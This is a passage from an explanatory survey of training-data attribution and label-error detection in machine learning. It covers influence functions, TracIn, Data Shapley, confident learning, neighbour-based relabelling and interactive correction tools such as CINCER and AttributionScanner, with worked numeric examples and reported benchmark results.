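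The ranking provides little evidence here because the researchers had put the red square on the sheep photos, so any sheep at the top of the list would be expected to have one. The map provides the main evidence, but in the watermark experiments by Clark and colleagues, ordinary maps highlighted a watermark even when it was uninformative. Nobody has run the same control for training-feature attribution, which would involve putting the red square on half the sheep and half the cows.

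In a further experiment, Bacha and George trained networks on photos of dogs, ships and cars, varying the share of dog photos with a coloured patch from none to all in 17 steps. They then added the patch to test photos of ships. As the share of patched dog photos rose, the networks more often mistook patched ships for dogs. A larger share of the top-scoring pixels in the most harmful training photos also fell inside the patch.

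A good method should produce this result, but the share could rise even if the maps treated every patch alike, because the selected photos are likely to include more with a patch when more dogs have one. Counting only photos that have the patch would separate the two effects. Each step also used only five test images, with ten training photos for each.

### Dividing up the prediction

Another approach goes back to shares, as in the ridge example. Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024), in *DualView*, replaced a network's last layer with a support vector machine, a linear classifier that builds its weights from a subset of the training examples. Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA*, developed this into a fuller method. If $f_i$ holds the network's last hidden activations for training example $i$, the score for class $c$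 splits into one term per example:

$$w_c^\top f_{\text{test}} = \sum_i \lambda_{ic}\, f_i^\top f_{\text{test}}$$

The coefficient $\lambda_{ic}$ is positive if the example belongs to class $c$, negative if it counts against the class, and zero if the classifier doesn't use it. Layer-wise relevance propagation then traces each term back to the pixels of the test photo and the training photo, producing a pair of maps that show what the two have in common.

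In one example, a network correctly classified a wolf, but an ordinary map marked the eyes and snout as evidence against "wolf". The paired maps showed that the training photos that counted most strongly against "wolf" were all of foxes, and highlighted their eyes and snouts. The network had apparently learned to associate that kind of face with foxes. A developer with only the ordinary map might have blamed the attribution method.

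Yolcu and colleagues also checked the maps by erasing parts of a handwritten 2. Three influential training digits shared its upper arc and two did not. Erasing the arc cut the scores of the three that shared it by about 67 per cent on average, and the scores of the other two by about 51 per cent. The difference is in the right direction, but it is not large and comes from a test on a single digit.

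To compare ranking methods, they put a box or a frame on some training photos of one animal, added the same mark to test photos of other animals, and kept the test photos that the network now misclassified as the first animal. Their method ranked the marked training photos perfectly, and the gradient cosine failed almost completely. However, they had compressed the network's millions of gradient values to 128 random combinations to save memory, which may have hurt the gradient cosine's results. Their own method was also sensitive to its settings, and on handwritten digits it was perfect with one setting and failed with three others.

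In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) applied the paired maps to a network that recognises individual gorillas in photos from the wild. A simple classifier trained on the network's activations could tell males from females. For most photos the maps highlighted the face and sex-related anatomy, but for mothers nursing an infant they often highlighted the infant as well. Nolting and colleagues call this a potential shortcut. A nursing infant is good evidence that a gorilla is female, but a classifier that relies on this cue may do worse on females without an infant. They did not test whether editing out the infants changed the predictions, so the shortcut remains unconfirmed.

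They also had problems with the maps. The usual method gives black pixels a score of zero, which left dark gorillas almost blank, so they measured relevance relative to each image's average colour instead. The maps on the test photo often looked alike from one training photo to another, because the network's activations for different gorillas were so similar. Ten training photos that produce the same map on the test photo are therefore not ten independent pieces of evidence.

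### Starting from a mistake

All of these searches start with a particular prediction, usually a wrong one, so they need a test example that exposes the fault. The red square could be found because the test sheep didn't have it. Developers more often set aside part of the same collection for testing. Every test sheep would then have had the square too, and the network would have looked excellent, with few mistakes to investigate. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call this dependence on a "good" validation set the biggest caveat to their approach, and suggest that people might build sets of difficult examples for the purpose.

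For text, a simpler first step is to compute pointwise mutual information, which measures how strongly each word goes with a label in the training data and needs neither a model nor a test set. This method produces a single list of five words for the whole training set, and in the film-review experiment one of the five was a number. The resulting score of 20 per cent is far below 98 or 99, but one number is enough to alert a developer to the ratings. Counting words can't detect a pattern such as overlap between two sentences, and it has no simple equivalent for pixels.

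Nobody has tested whether heat maps on training images help people find faults. The result from the nine students may not carry over, because their difficulty was telling which words mattered in a long review. When a row of sheep photos has red squares in the corner, people can see the squares without a heat map. To be useful, highlighting would have to help people notice artifacts they otherwise overlook in the training photos, such as a slight change in lighting or the blue strips that padding had added to the aeroplane photos.

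## Ranking training examples to find wrong labels, and repeating the ranking

Finding wrong labels does not require a test example that exposes the fault, because each training example's recorded label can be compared with the model's prediction. The usual procedure is to score every training example and have a person check the most suspicious first. Influence functions provide one such score.

### From a small change in weight to a score

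Suppose a developer gives one training example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. Training then minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(z_i,\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)$$

and ends at slightly different parameters $\theta_\varepsilon$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\ell(z_i,\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

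As $\varepsilon$ rises from zero, the second term adds $\nabla_\theta\ell(z)$ per unit of weight. The parameters also move, which changes the first term by $H$ times the movement, where $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. The total has to stay at zero, so the two changes cancel:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla_\theta\ell(z,\hat\theta) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

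Removing the example amounts to setting $\varepsilon = -1/N$, as Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, explain. The parameters then move by about $\frac1N H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(z)$, and the loss on a test example changes by about

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z)$$

Self-influence uses the training example as its own test example. Without the constant $1/N$, it is

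$$\nabla_\theta\ell(z)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z)$$

The ranking score estimates how much worse the model would do on an example if it had been trained without it. A correctly labelled image of a dog has thousands of other dog images to support its label, so removing it changes little. If the same image is labelled "bird", hardly any other examples support that label, so the model's fit to it depends on having trained on that image.

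### Three ones and a mistyped nine

Four measurements of the same quantity are 1, 1, 1 and 9, where the 9 is a typing error for 1. The model is a single number $\theta$ and the loss is $\frac12(\theta-y)^2$. The best fit is the average, 3. Each gradient is $\theta - y$, and $H$ is 1.

| Recorded value | Gradient | Loss | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (three times) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | −6 | 18 | 36 |

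The wrong value has the largest gradient, and its gradient points the opposite way from the others. Both self-influence and plain loss rank it first.

The formula predicts that removing the 9 will move the fit to $3 + \frac14(-6) = 1.5$, but the true value is 1. The formula underestimates the change because it uses the curvature of the full dataset, and removing one of four examples takes away a quarter of that curvature. Dividing the predicted change of −1.5 by the remaining three quarters gives the true change, −2. With 1,000 measurements, the error would be 0.1 per cent of the change.

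In this example self-influence is twice the loss, so both give the same ranking. The rankings can differ when examples have features. Suppose the model is a line through the origin, $y = \theta x$, and the true rule is $y = x$. Three training points are at (1, 1), and a fourth should be at (3, 3) but someone typed (3, 9). The best fit is $\theta = 2.5$, and $H$ is 3.

| Training point | Prediction minus label | Loss | Gradient | Self-influence |
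|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), three times | 1.5 | 1.125 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| (3, 9) | −1.5 | 1.125 | −4.5 | 6.75 |

All four losses are equal because the mislabeled point lies far out and has pulled the line toward it. Self-influence still ranks that point first by a wide margin, even though the formula poorly predicts the effect of removing it. The formula gives a new slope of 2.125, but the true slope is 1.

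The same property can cause false alarms. An unusual example with a correct label also has few others like it, so it can have high self-influence.

### Emails with flipped labels

Koh and Liang tested self-influence in 2017 on emails from the energy company Enron. They flipped the labels, spam or legitimate, of a random 10 per cent of the training emails and trained a simple linear classifier. They then simulated a person who checks emails in a given order and corrects every wrong label. Checking in order of self-influence repaired the classifier soonest, followed by checking the emails with the highest training loss first, and then by checking at random.

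The loss baseline is important because it takes very little compute. A developer gets every training loss from one pass through the data, while $H$ for a network with 11 million parameters would have more than 100 trillion entries. A method that needs more compute is worth using only if it finds clearly more wrong labels than a list sorted by loss.

### TracIn and Data Shapley

TracIn, which dates from 2020, avoids $H$ altogether. It follows the training process and credits each example with the changes in test loss that its own training steps cause. In practice, developers save the parameters at several checkpoints and use the approximation

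$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{t}\eta_t\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\theta_t)^\top\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z_{\text{test}},\theta_t)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the size of the training steps around checkpoint $t$. The early checkpoints can help with wrong labels. A large network may eventually memorise a wrong label, after which both its loss and its gradient are small, but the gradient was large before that happened.

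Data Shapley applies the Shapley value, which SHAP uses for features, to training examples. An example's score is the average change in the model's performance from adding it to the training set, taken over all possible orders of adding the examples. For the mistyped 9, performance is minus the loss on a trusted value of 1, and the estimate is 0 when there are no data. Adding the 9 lowers performance by 31.5 if it comes first, 8 if second, about 3.6 if third and 2 if last. The average of these changes, about −11.3, is its score, while each 1 scores about 3.3.

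With more than a few dozen examples, nobody can try every combination, so developers estimate the average from a sample. Averaging can also hide rare but serious harm. In *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026) construct a game with four useful players and two distractors. Each distractor adds 5 points to any group, but the four useful players earn a 60-point bonus only when all four are present without a distractor. The Shapley value gives each distractor a credit of +3, because it destroys the bonus in few of the possible joining orders. An alternative called the least core chooses credits to minimize the largest shortfall between any group's value and its members' total credit. Two versions of it give each distractor −10.

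### More wrong labels found, but no better a model

In October 2026, Kera and colleagues tried these scores on Enron emails. They flipped the labels of 20 per cent of 489 emails and trained naive Bayes, a simple classifier, on counts of the emails' short character sequences. They then restored labels, starting with the lowest-scoring emails. The table gives the share of flipped labels found after checking as many emails as there were flips, and the classifier's accuracy after checking 35 per cent of the emails, both averaged over five repetitions.

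| Order of checking | Flipped labels found | Accuracy after checking 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.4% | 72.3% |
| Data Shapley | 43.3% | 74.3% |
| Least core, smallest credits | 27.3% | 74.1% |
| Entropic least core | 28.6% | 74.2% |

The entropic least core is their own smoothed version of the least core. Data Shapley found far more of the flipped labels than either least-core method, yet all three led to the same accuracy, within a standard error of about 1.2 points. Perhaps the least-core methods found fewer but more damaging errors. Or this kind of classifier, which adds up counts over many emails, may tolerate random flips so well that 15 more corrections make no visible difference. Either way, counting the wrong labels found is a poor substitute for retraining and testing the model. The experiment didn't compare these methods with training loss or influence functions, so it can't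 show whether Data Shapley was worth training 5,000 classifiers in each repetition.

### Confidence and neighbours

Confident learning starts from the probabilities that a model assigns to each class. Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, describe three scores from this approach, all of which are lower for more suspicious labels:

- Self-confidence is the probability of the recorded label.
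- Normalised margin is that probability minus the highest probability of any other class.
- Confidence-weighted entropy is self-confidence divided by a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes.

Suppose two photos are both labeled "cat". One is a clear photo of a dog, and the model gives 0.1 to "cat", 0.8 to "dog" and 0.1 to "fox". The other is blurred, and the model gives 0.1 to "cat" and 0.45 each to "dog" and "fox".

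| Photo | Self-confidence | Normalised margin | Confidence-weighted entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 0.10 | −0.70 | 0.17 |
| Blurred animal | 0.10 | −0.35 | 0.12 |

Self-confidence can't separate the clear dog photo from the blurred photo. The margin ranks the dog first, while the entropy score ranks the blurred photo first. The margin is therefore better for finding labels that are plainly wrong.

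Sorting by self-confidence is the same as sorting by loss, since the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the recorded label's probability. The important difference is which model supplies the probability. Confident learning normally uses cross-validation, so each example's probabilities come from a model that never trained on it, and memorisation can't hide a wrong label.

Dang and colleagues instead propose comparing each training example with its neighbours, the most similar examples in a small auxiliary set, judging similarity by the activations in the network's second-to-last layer. Their method scores each training example by the share of its neighbours that have the same label. It then flags the lowest-scoring examples and replaces their labels with the most common label among their neighbours. In tests with several kinds of label noise, it did better than both gradient-based and confidence-based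 methods.

The method depends on mislabelled examples staying close to their true class inside the network, as Dang and colleagues observed for film reviews with 10 per cent of the labels randomised. Their mathematical explanation is less convincing, because it shows that once a network has fitted its training labels, examples with the same *recorded* label tend to be most alike. A mislabelled example that the network has memorised would then sit close to the wrong class. The method should therefore work best while there are too few wrong labels to substantially change how the network represents examples.

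### Nine thousand photos with wrong labels

In a larger test, described in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photos, about 20 per cent of them mislabelled, and set aside another 5,000 with verified labels. They then ranked the training photos by how much each appeared to harm the network's behaviour on the verified photos.

"Behaviour" could mean the loss, the raw score of the correct class (its logit), or the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels among the top 1 per cent and the top 10 per cent of the ranking, averaged over three training runs. In a random selection, about 19 to 20 per cent of the labels were wrong.

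| Method | Loss | Logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 84.3, 51.1 | 99.5, 38.9 | 89.9, 51.4 |
| TracIn | 81.0, 53.7 | 97.0, 83.1 | 90.2, 70.4 |
| Influence functions | 96.4, 65.1 | 99.5, 49.2 | 99.2, 78.1 |

The influence functions used LiSSA, an algorithm that approximates the effect of $H^{-1}$ without computing $H$. Someone with time to check only 450 photos would do well with almost any entry in the table. For 4,500 photos, the choice matters much more, and the best behaviour differs between methods. Removing the top 10 per cent and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 points for TracIn with logits, but by only 1.1 points with the loss, the usual default.

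When training examples were ranked by the similarity of hidden activations, only 24.6 per cent of the top 1 per cent had wrong labels. This ranking ignored the labels, unlike the more successful neighbour method, which uses similarity only to choose which examples' labels to compare.

Li and colleagues didn't include self-confidence or training loss as a baseline either. Their results show that influence scores can find random label errors very well, but not that a developer needs influence scores to find those errors.

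### When the errors follow a pattern

All of these experiments flipped or replaced labels at random, but errors in real data often have a cause, and one cause can produce thousands of them. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 pages in the standard benchmark for classifying scanned documents. The pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. About 10.5 per cent of the labels were wrong, with a rate of 1.5 per cent for résumés and 31.3 per cent for letters.

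Published models nevertheless agree with up to 98.8 per cent of the benchmark's test labels. If about 10.5 per cent of the test labels are wrong, as in the rest of the benchmark, a model with that level of agreement disagrees with the label on only 1.2 per cent of pages. Even if every disagreement were a label error, a developer who checked only those pages would find about 11 per cent of the errors. On the other 89 per cent of errors, the model gives the same wrong answer as the label. A ranking by confidence might still put some of these near the top, but the model has learned most of the mistakes as if they were part of the task.

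This can happen in a variation on the mistyped 9 example. Suppose the data are three 1s and four 9s, and every 9 is wrong for the same reason. The average is about 5.6, so the 1s are further from it than the 9s. Loss and self-influence therefore both rank the three *correct* values first.

The pages may have helped models learn the mistakes. In the test set, 35.2 per cent of pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, so a model can repeat an error it memorised in training. Litigation codes are printed on 92 per cent of all pages, and a classifier that used only features of these codes was 69 per cent accurate. Earlier researchers had used explanation methods and noticed that document classifiers often relied on the codes, but they did not investigate further.

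A ranking whose standard for correct labels comes from the faulty labels can't easily avoid this problem. Using verified examples, like the 5,000 photos in the CIFAR-10 test, can avoid it, provided that somebody has decided what each label means. The document benchmark had no published definitions of its 16 categories until the audit supplied them.

### Checking influence scores by retraining

An influence score is meant to predict the effect of removing a training example and retraining. Basu and colleagues tested this in 2020, starting with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species. They used networks small enough to compute $H$ exactly. They picked the test flower with the highest loss, removed training flowers one at a time, continued training, and compared the actual changes in loss with the predicted ones.

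For a network with one small hidden layer, the rank correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also did worse. On larger datasets, the results also depended heavily on the test example. Basu and colleagues linked the failures to the sharper curvature of the loss in deeper networks, which makes an approximation based on tiny changes less accurate.

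In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each kind of network and found no significant effect of depth or width. They suggested that the earlier trend came from a lack of statistical testing. With larger networks and datasets, though, their results agreed with the earlier ones. The estimates matched retraining only for a small network on handwritten digits, and the match became much worse as networks grew.

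Epifano and colleagues object mainly to how the retraining is done. Starting from scratch for every removed example is too slow, so researchers usually continue from the trained parameters. This worked smoothly for a small network on Iris, but on handwritten digits the test loss jumped around during the extra training, which suggests that the network had left the minimum where it had settled. The measured change then includes movement unrelated to the removed example, so even a good estimate can fail to match it. Epifano and colleagues also showed that the rank correlation can be 0.85 both when the predicted changes are close to the real ones and when they are far off. These are good reasons to distrust the check, but they don't show that the influence estimates for large networks are right.

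### New seeds, new orders

Even a perfect forecast for one network may not hold for another. Karthikeyan K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 1,000 training images. They changed the random starting weights, the order of the data or the batch size (the number of examples processed per step), one at a time, and compared the scores for each of 200 test images. The table gives the average rank correlation between two networks' scores, then the overlap between their top tenths. The top tenths of unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10 per cent.

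| Method | New starting weights | New order | New batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the example | 0.04, 19% | 0.05, 17% | 0.12, 27% |
| Influence functions | 0.01, 26% | 0.07, 33% | 0.01, 30% |
| TracIn, checkpoint version | 0.83, 56% | 0.95, 79% | 0.94, 75% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.87, 55% | 0.96, 71% | 0.95, 72% |

The first row is the most troubling because the other methods are meant to approximate actual retraining. Removing one image out of 1,000 has so little effect that other differences between training runs outweigh it. Karthikeyan K and Søgaard call every method extremely sensitive. That seems too harsh for TracIn's correlations, although almost half of its top images changed with the starting weights.

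Gradient cosine and two other methods gave some of the steadiest scores but did worst at finding poisoned images that the researchers had planted in the training data. Averaging each method's scores over several networks helped, and the averaged version of TracIn did best on both datasets.

An influence score averaged over several training runs can still be mostly noise. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) trained ten networks with each training image and ten without it, took five checkpoints from each, and tested whether the image's effect on each test image differed from zero. They did this for all 250,000 pairs of training and test images in a small sample of CIFAR-10. The average p-value was 0.69 with different starting weights and 0.49 with different data orders, compared with about 0.5 for pure noise. For a set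 of 150 handwritten digits with fixed starting weights, the average was 0.025, so influence is sometimes quite repeatable. They found a few stable pairs in each experiment and recommend trusting attribution scores only for those.

### Influence as a spread of outcomes

Two proposals from 2025 include the randomness of training in their definition of influence. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) measure an example's influence by how easily someone could tell from a model's test result whether the example had been in the training set. Training many times with the example and many times without it would give two distributions of results. If both are bell-shaped with the same width, the influence $\mu$ is the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. A test that raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time detects the example's removal 26 per cent of the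 time when $\mu = 1$ and 91 per cent of the time when $\mu = 3$.

The algorithm needs only one run because it collects evidence at every step, comparing the gradients of batches that include the example with those of batches that don't. When the researchers shuffled a set of handwritten digits, the algorithm selected much the same examples each time, unlike influence functions and TracIn.

Panda and colleagues use an example to show why the choice of one number matters. Removing one training example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing, so the average gain is the same. A developer who will train once should remove the first, and one who will train many times and keep the best model should remove the second. Their measure relies on a theorem that the effects of many small training steps add up to a bell-shaped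 distribution, for which one number is enough, so it can't represent the effect of removing the second example well. It also measures how detectable an effect is, so a tiny effect that never varies can score higher than a large one that does, which isn't always what someone cleaning a dataset wants.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) also compares the distributions of a model's outputs with and without an example, but lets the user choose how to compare them. Suppose every network gives a photo a probability of 0.7 for "dog", but without one training example, half give 0.5 and half give 0.9. The average is still 0.7, so an ordinary influence score would be zero. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values have to shift to turn one distribution into the other, is 0.2. In a small curve-fitting task, the training point with the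 largest effect on the average prediction was different from the one with the largest Wasserstein distance. Removing the point with the largest Wasserstein distance made the predictions much more uncertain.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive influence functions from this framework without assuming that the loss has a single minimum. Under certain conditions, the formula approximates the result of tracking an example's effect through a very long training run. This helps explain why influence functions can work for deep networks.

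### Twelve methods, several questions

Different methods can rank training examples differently even for a single trained model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, the output of a separate text-embedding model, and shared words. Methods from the same family produced moderately similar rankings of the training documents. Agreement between families was low and depended on the task, but it changed little across language models.

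Some disagreement between influence methods arises because they measure different things. Li and colleagues point out that every influence score depends on three choices: which behaviour to explain, what to do to the training example, and how the model would then train. They tested a linear classifier for clothing pictures, for which they could compute many of the scores exactly. Taking one extra training step on an example and letting the model settle fully after a small change in the example's weight gave nearly uncorrelated rankings, though neither ranking was wrong. Comparing two methods therefore makes sense only when all three choices match, just as comparing feature attributions makes sense only when they use the same baseline.

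Earlier studies had found that methods from one family that need little compute often do about as well in practice as compute-heavy methods from another. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that this is because the methods may agree on which of two documents matters more, even though their full rankings differ. To test this, they took random pairs of documents and used the difference in one method's scores to predict which document another method would choose. But with a single predictor, this measures little more than the share of pairs that the two methods put in the same order. Kendall's $\tau$, a common rank correlation, is that share minus the share in the opposite order. Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.2 means agreement on 60 per cent of pairs, so the prediction test and the rank correlation measure largely the same thing. Agreement about the top of the list would better explain the practical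 success, because most uses depend only on the top.

### How noisy scores can still find wrong labels

Influence scores for single predictions are barely consistent from one network to the next, yet almost every photo at the top of the CIFAR-10 rankings had a wrong label. These findings are compatible because a ranking used to find wrong labels only has to separate mislabeled photos from correctly labeled ones, and the order within each group doesn't matter.

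Suppose a share $p$ of the labels is wrong. Every training run puts all the wrong labels first, but otherwise the order is random. For a large dataset, the rank correlation between two runs is then

$$\rho = 3p(1-p)$$

When 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, the correlation is only 0.03 even though the method finds every error every time, so the correlation alone is misleading. It is 0.27 with 10 per cent wrong labels and 0.48 with 20 per cent.

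Wrongly labelled examples can form a separate group because their gradients tend to be large and to point against those of correctly labelled examples, like the −6 among the 2s. The scores of two correctly labelled dog photos differ far less, and a new random seed can easily reverse their order. Ranking against 5,000 verified photos also averages out some of the noise in the score for any single test photo.

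Some evidence fits this account. In the CIFAR-10 test, at least 96 per cent of the photos that influence functions ranked in the top 1 per cent had wrong labels, with a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points over the three runs. In the test with zeros and ones, the influence rankings of two networks had almost no correlation, but their top tenths overlapped by 26 to 33 per cent, about three times the overlap expected by chance. The top of the list was more stable than the rest, even though nobody had planted wrong labels in this test.

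The evidence is still indirect, because the two experiments used different networks, amounts of data and targets, and the one on zeros and ones used only single test images as targets. Even if the share of wrong labels is steady across runs, the photos may differ. The CIFAR-10 training set had about 9,000 wrong labels, and the top 1 per cent is 450 photos. Two runs could each pick 450 of the wrong labels at random, score 100 per cent, and have only about 23 photos in common. A direct test would flip some labels, train ten networks, and measure how well the same scores repeat for single predictions, how many wrong labels they find and how often they find the same ones.

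Until someone runs that test, the safest use of these rankings is to decide which examples a person checks first. A false alarm then wastes only the time spent checking a correct label. Deleting the top-ranked examples without checking them is riskier, and so is telling someone that a particular photo caused a particular mistake, because the ranking might put a different photo first if the network were trained with another seed.

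## People correcting labels with the help of explanations

A ranked list shows which labels to check first, but a person still has to decide whether each label is wrong and what to replace it with. In *Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks* (2018), ten people corrected a collection of handwritten digits with 3,330 planted errors, looking only at images where a classifier disagreed with the label. Accuracy rose from 94.37 to 99.05 per cent on average. The participants hardly needed explanations, because handwritten digits are easy to read. Explanations might matter more when the right label is harder to see, and several researchers have built correction tools that include them.

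### A new example and the old one that conflicts with it

Teso, Bontempelli and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, proposed CINCER for data that arrives one example at a time, such as activities that people report to a phone assistant. Earlier systems asked a person to check a new label if the model strongly disagreed with it. A wrong label that slipped past this check, or was in the data from the start, stayed there and could lead the model to accept similar errors later. CINCER therefore asks about old examples as well:

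1. The model gives each class a probability for the new example. CINCER subtracts the probability of the recorded label from that of the predicted class. If the difference is below a threshold (0.2 in the experiments), it adds the example without asking anyone.
2. Otherwise, it looks for a counter-example, which is the training example whose removal would most raise the probability of the new example's recorded label.
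3. A person sees the two examples together and can relabel either or both.
4. The model trains again on the corrected data.

Retraining without each old example in turn would take too long, so CINCER estimates the effect with influence functions. For a new example $\tilde z$, it picks the training example $z_k$ with the largest value of

$$-\nabla_\theta\ell(\tilde z)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z_k)$$

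The earlier measurements were 1, 1, 1 and a mistyped 9, with a fit of 3 and $H$ equal to 1. A new, correct measurement of 1 has a gradient of 2. The old 1s each score −4 and the 9 scores 12, so the 9 is the counter-example. Someone who checked only the new measurement would confirm it and leave the typing error in place.

Teso and colleagues found ordinary influence estimates too unreliable for this, partly because training rarely stops at an exact minimum. They replaced $H$ with the Fisher information matrix, an average of products of gradients that never gives negative curvature, and computed it only for the network's last layer. They also limited the search to examples labelled with the class the model predicted. If a new photo is labelled "cat" and the model predicts "dog", the person sees a training photo labelled "dog". If that photo really shows a dog, the new label is probably wrong,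 but if it shows a cat, its label may have caused the model's mistake.

The experiments covered five datasets, including incomes, breast tumours and newsgroup posts, with 20 per cent of the training labels corrupted at random. Teso and colleagues describe no human participants, so the corrections were simulated. CINCER corrected between 33 and 80 per cent more examples than two alternatives, one limited to questions about new examples and one that deleted counter-examples instead of relabelling them. Overall, it found about 75 per cent of the wrong labels, compared with 50 per cent for the other methods. Only about 5 per cent of its questions involved two correct labels.

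All the methods asked roughly the same number of questions, but each CINCER question covers two labels. CINCER corrected about one old example for every two new ones, which is enough to account for the rise from 50 to 75 per cent. The choice of the second example also mattered, since picking the nearest neighbour instead led to less accurate models. However, the simulated annotator already knew the right label, so it couldn't benefit from an explanation. The experiments therefore show that asking about a well-chosen second label is useful, but not whether seeing the pair helps a person judge either label.

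### Neighbours as context

*Label Noise in Context* (Desmond, Finegan-Dollak et al., 2020) presents a tool for short texts that shows a suspicious example beside the examples most similar to it. One forum question, "Unexpected increase in running ability", had the label "sports". The most similar questions under "sports" were about volleyball scoring and having two coaches, while those under "fitness" were about stamina and running goals. A reviewer who sees both lists can tell that "fitness" is the better label in this collection, even though "sports" sounds reasonable on its own.

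For each example, the tool first has several classifiers that did not train on it vote on the label. It then drops an example from the suspects if its recorded label is the most common one among its nearest neighbours. For each remaining suspect, it shows the closest examples from the current class and from each class the classifiers proposed.

Desmond and colleagues planted errors in five datasets. Some errors were random, and others used the wrong label that a classifier rated most likely, as a confused person might. The table gives precision, the share of flagged labels that were really wrong, followed by F1, which also accounts for the share of wrong labels that the method found. The filter here measures similarity using a neural network's activations.

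| Rule for flagging a label | Random errors | Random, with filter | Plausible errors | Plausible, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classifiers agree on a replacement | 0.732, 0.695 | 0.819, 0.721 | 0.717, 0.666 | 0.779, 0.585 |
| All classifiers reject the label | 0.672, 0.760 | 0.774, 0.800 | 0.647, 0.652 | 0.713, 0.581 |
| Most trees in a random forest reject it | 0.734, 0.787 | 0.801, 0.803 | 0.667, 0.477 | 0.718, 0.430 |

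With the strictest rule and random errors, the filter cuts false alarms from about 27 to 18 in every 100 flagged labels. With plausible errors, it also reduces false alarms, but it misses so many more wrong labels that F1 falls. Desmond and colleagues say this happens because the network learned from the uncorrected labels and so placed some of the errors among examples of the wrong class.

These figures describe the flagging. Desmond and colleagues give worked examples to support the claim that context helps reviewers, but they report no test with reviewers. In one example, questions about when to eat before exercise appeared under both "health" and "fitness". Relabelling can't solve this problem, because somebody has to decide where one class ends and the other begins. Showing people the nearest training examples also had mixed results when they judged labels for ImageNet photos and dog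 breeds.

### Marking a whole group of images

Xuan, Ono and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionScanner*, group images so that an analyst can mark many at once. SpRAy, the method that found the horse watermark, groups maps by where the highlighting falls. AttributionScanner groups images by what the network detected in the highlighted places. It lays a Grad-CAM map over the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a list of activations $F_{ij}$ for each cell of a coarse grid, and computes the weighted average

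$$F_W = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,F_{ij}$$

where the weights $W_{ij}$ come from the map and add up to 1. Suppose the activations are $(1, 0)$ where there is hair and $(0, 1)$ where there is a mouth. A portrait with 90 per cent of the weight on the hair gets $(0.9, 0.1)$, and one with 20 per cent gets $(0.2, 0.8)$, so the two would end up in different groups wherever the hair and mouth are in the picture.

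For each group, the analyst sees a synthetic summary picture and the network's accuracy. High accuracy with the highlighting in the wrong place suggests an artifact. Low accuracy despite highlighting in the right place suggests wrong labels, because the network used the relevant feature and its predictions still differed from the labels.

Ten machine-learning experts tried the system. One task was to check a classifier that recognised grey hair in celebrity photos with 98 per cent accuracy. The experts found groups of photos that the network classified perfectly while its maps highlighted the mouth and eyes. They also found two groups containing photos labelled "gray hair" of people without it, which the network had classified correctly. The maps helped organise the search, and the experts found the first of these two groups while looking through the groups most likely to involve an artifact.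 But they noticed the wrong labels because the network's predictions differed from them, which fits the finding that a map often looks much the same whether or not the label is wrong.

Xuan and colleagues measured the accuracy gain only for artifacts. They added noise to the highlighted regions in the groups that the experts had marked, then retrained the networks. For a bird classifier that relied on backgrounds, accuracy rose from 85.7 to 89.6 per cent, and to 90.4 when software extended the experts' marks to similar groups. The hair classifier's accuracy barely changed. They did not report how many wrong labels the experts found or how accurate the networks were after relabelling. All ten experts said they were confident in their findings, but the study had no comparison group. The experts might have found the same errors from a plain list of photos where the network and the label disagreed.

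### Starting from examples an expert has checked

In the tools so far, a person responds to possible errors flagged by a model trained on faulty data. Adebayo (2022), who also led the flipped-label study, reverses this order in *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*. In model guiding, an expert first annotates a small audit set of new examples, between 25 and 150 in the experiments. For each example, the expert gives the correct label, the values of some understandable features, whether each feature should count for or against the output, and a confidence score. For a loan application, the features might be income, assets and credit score.

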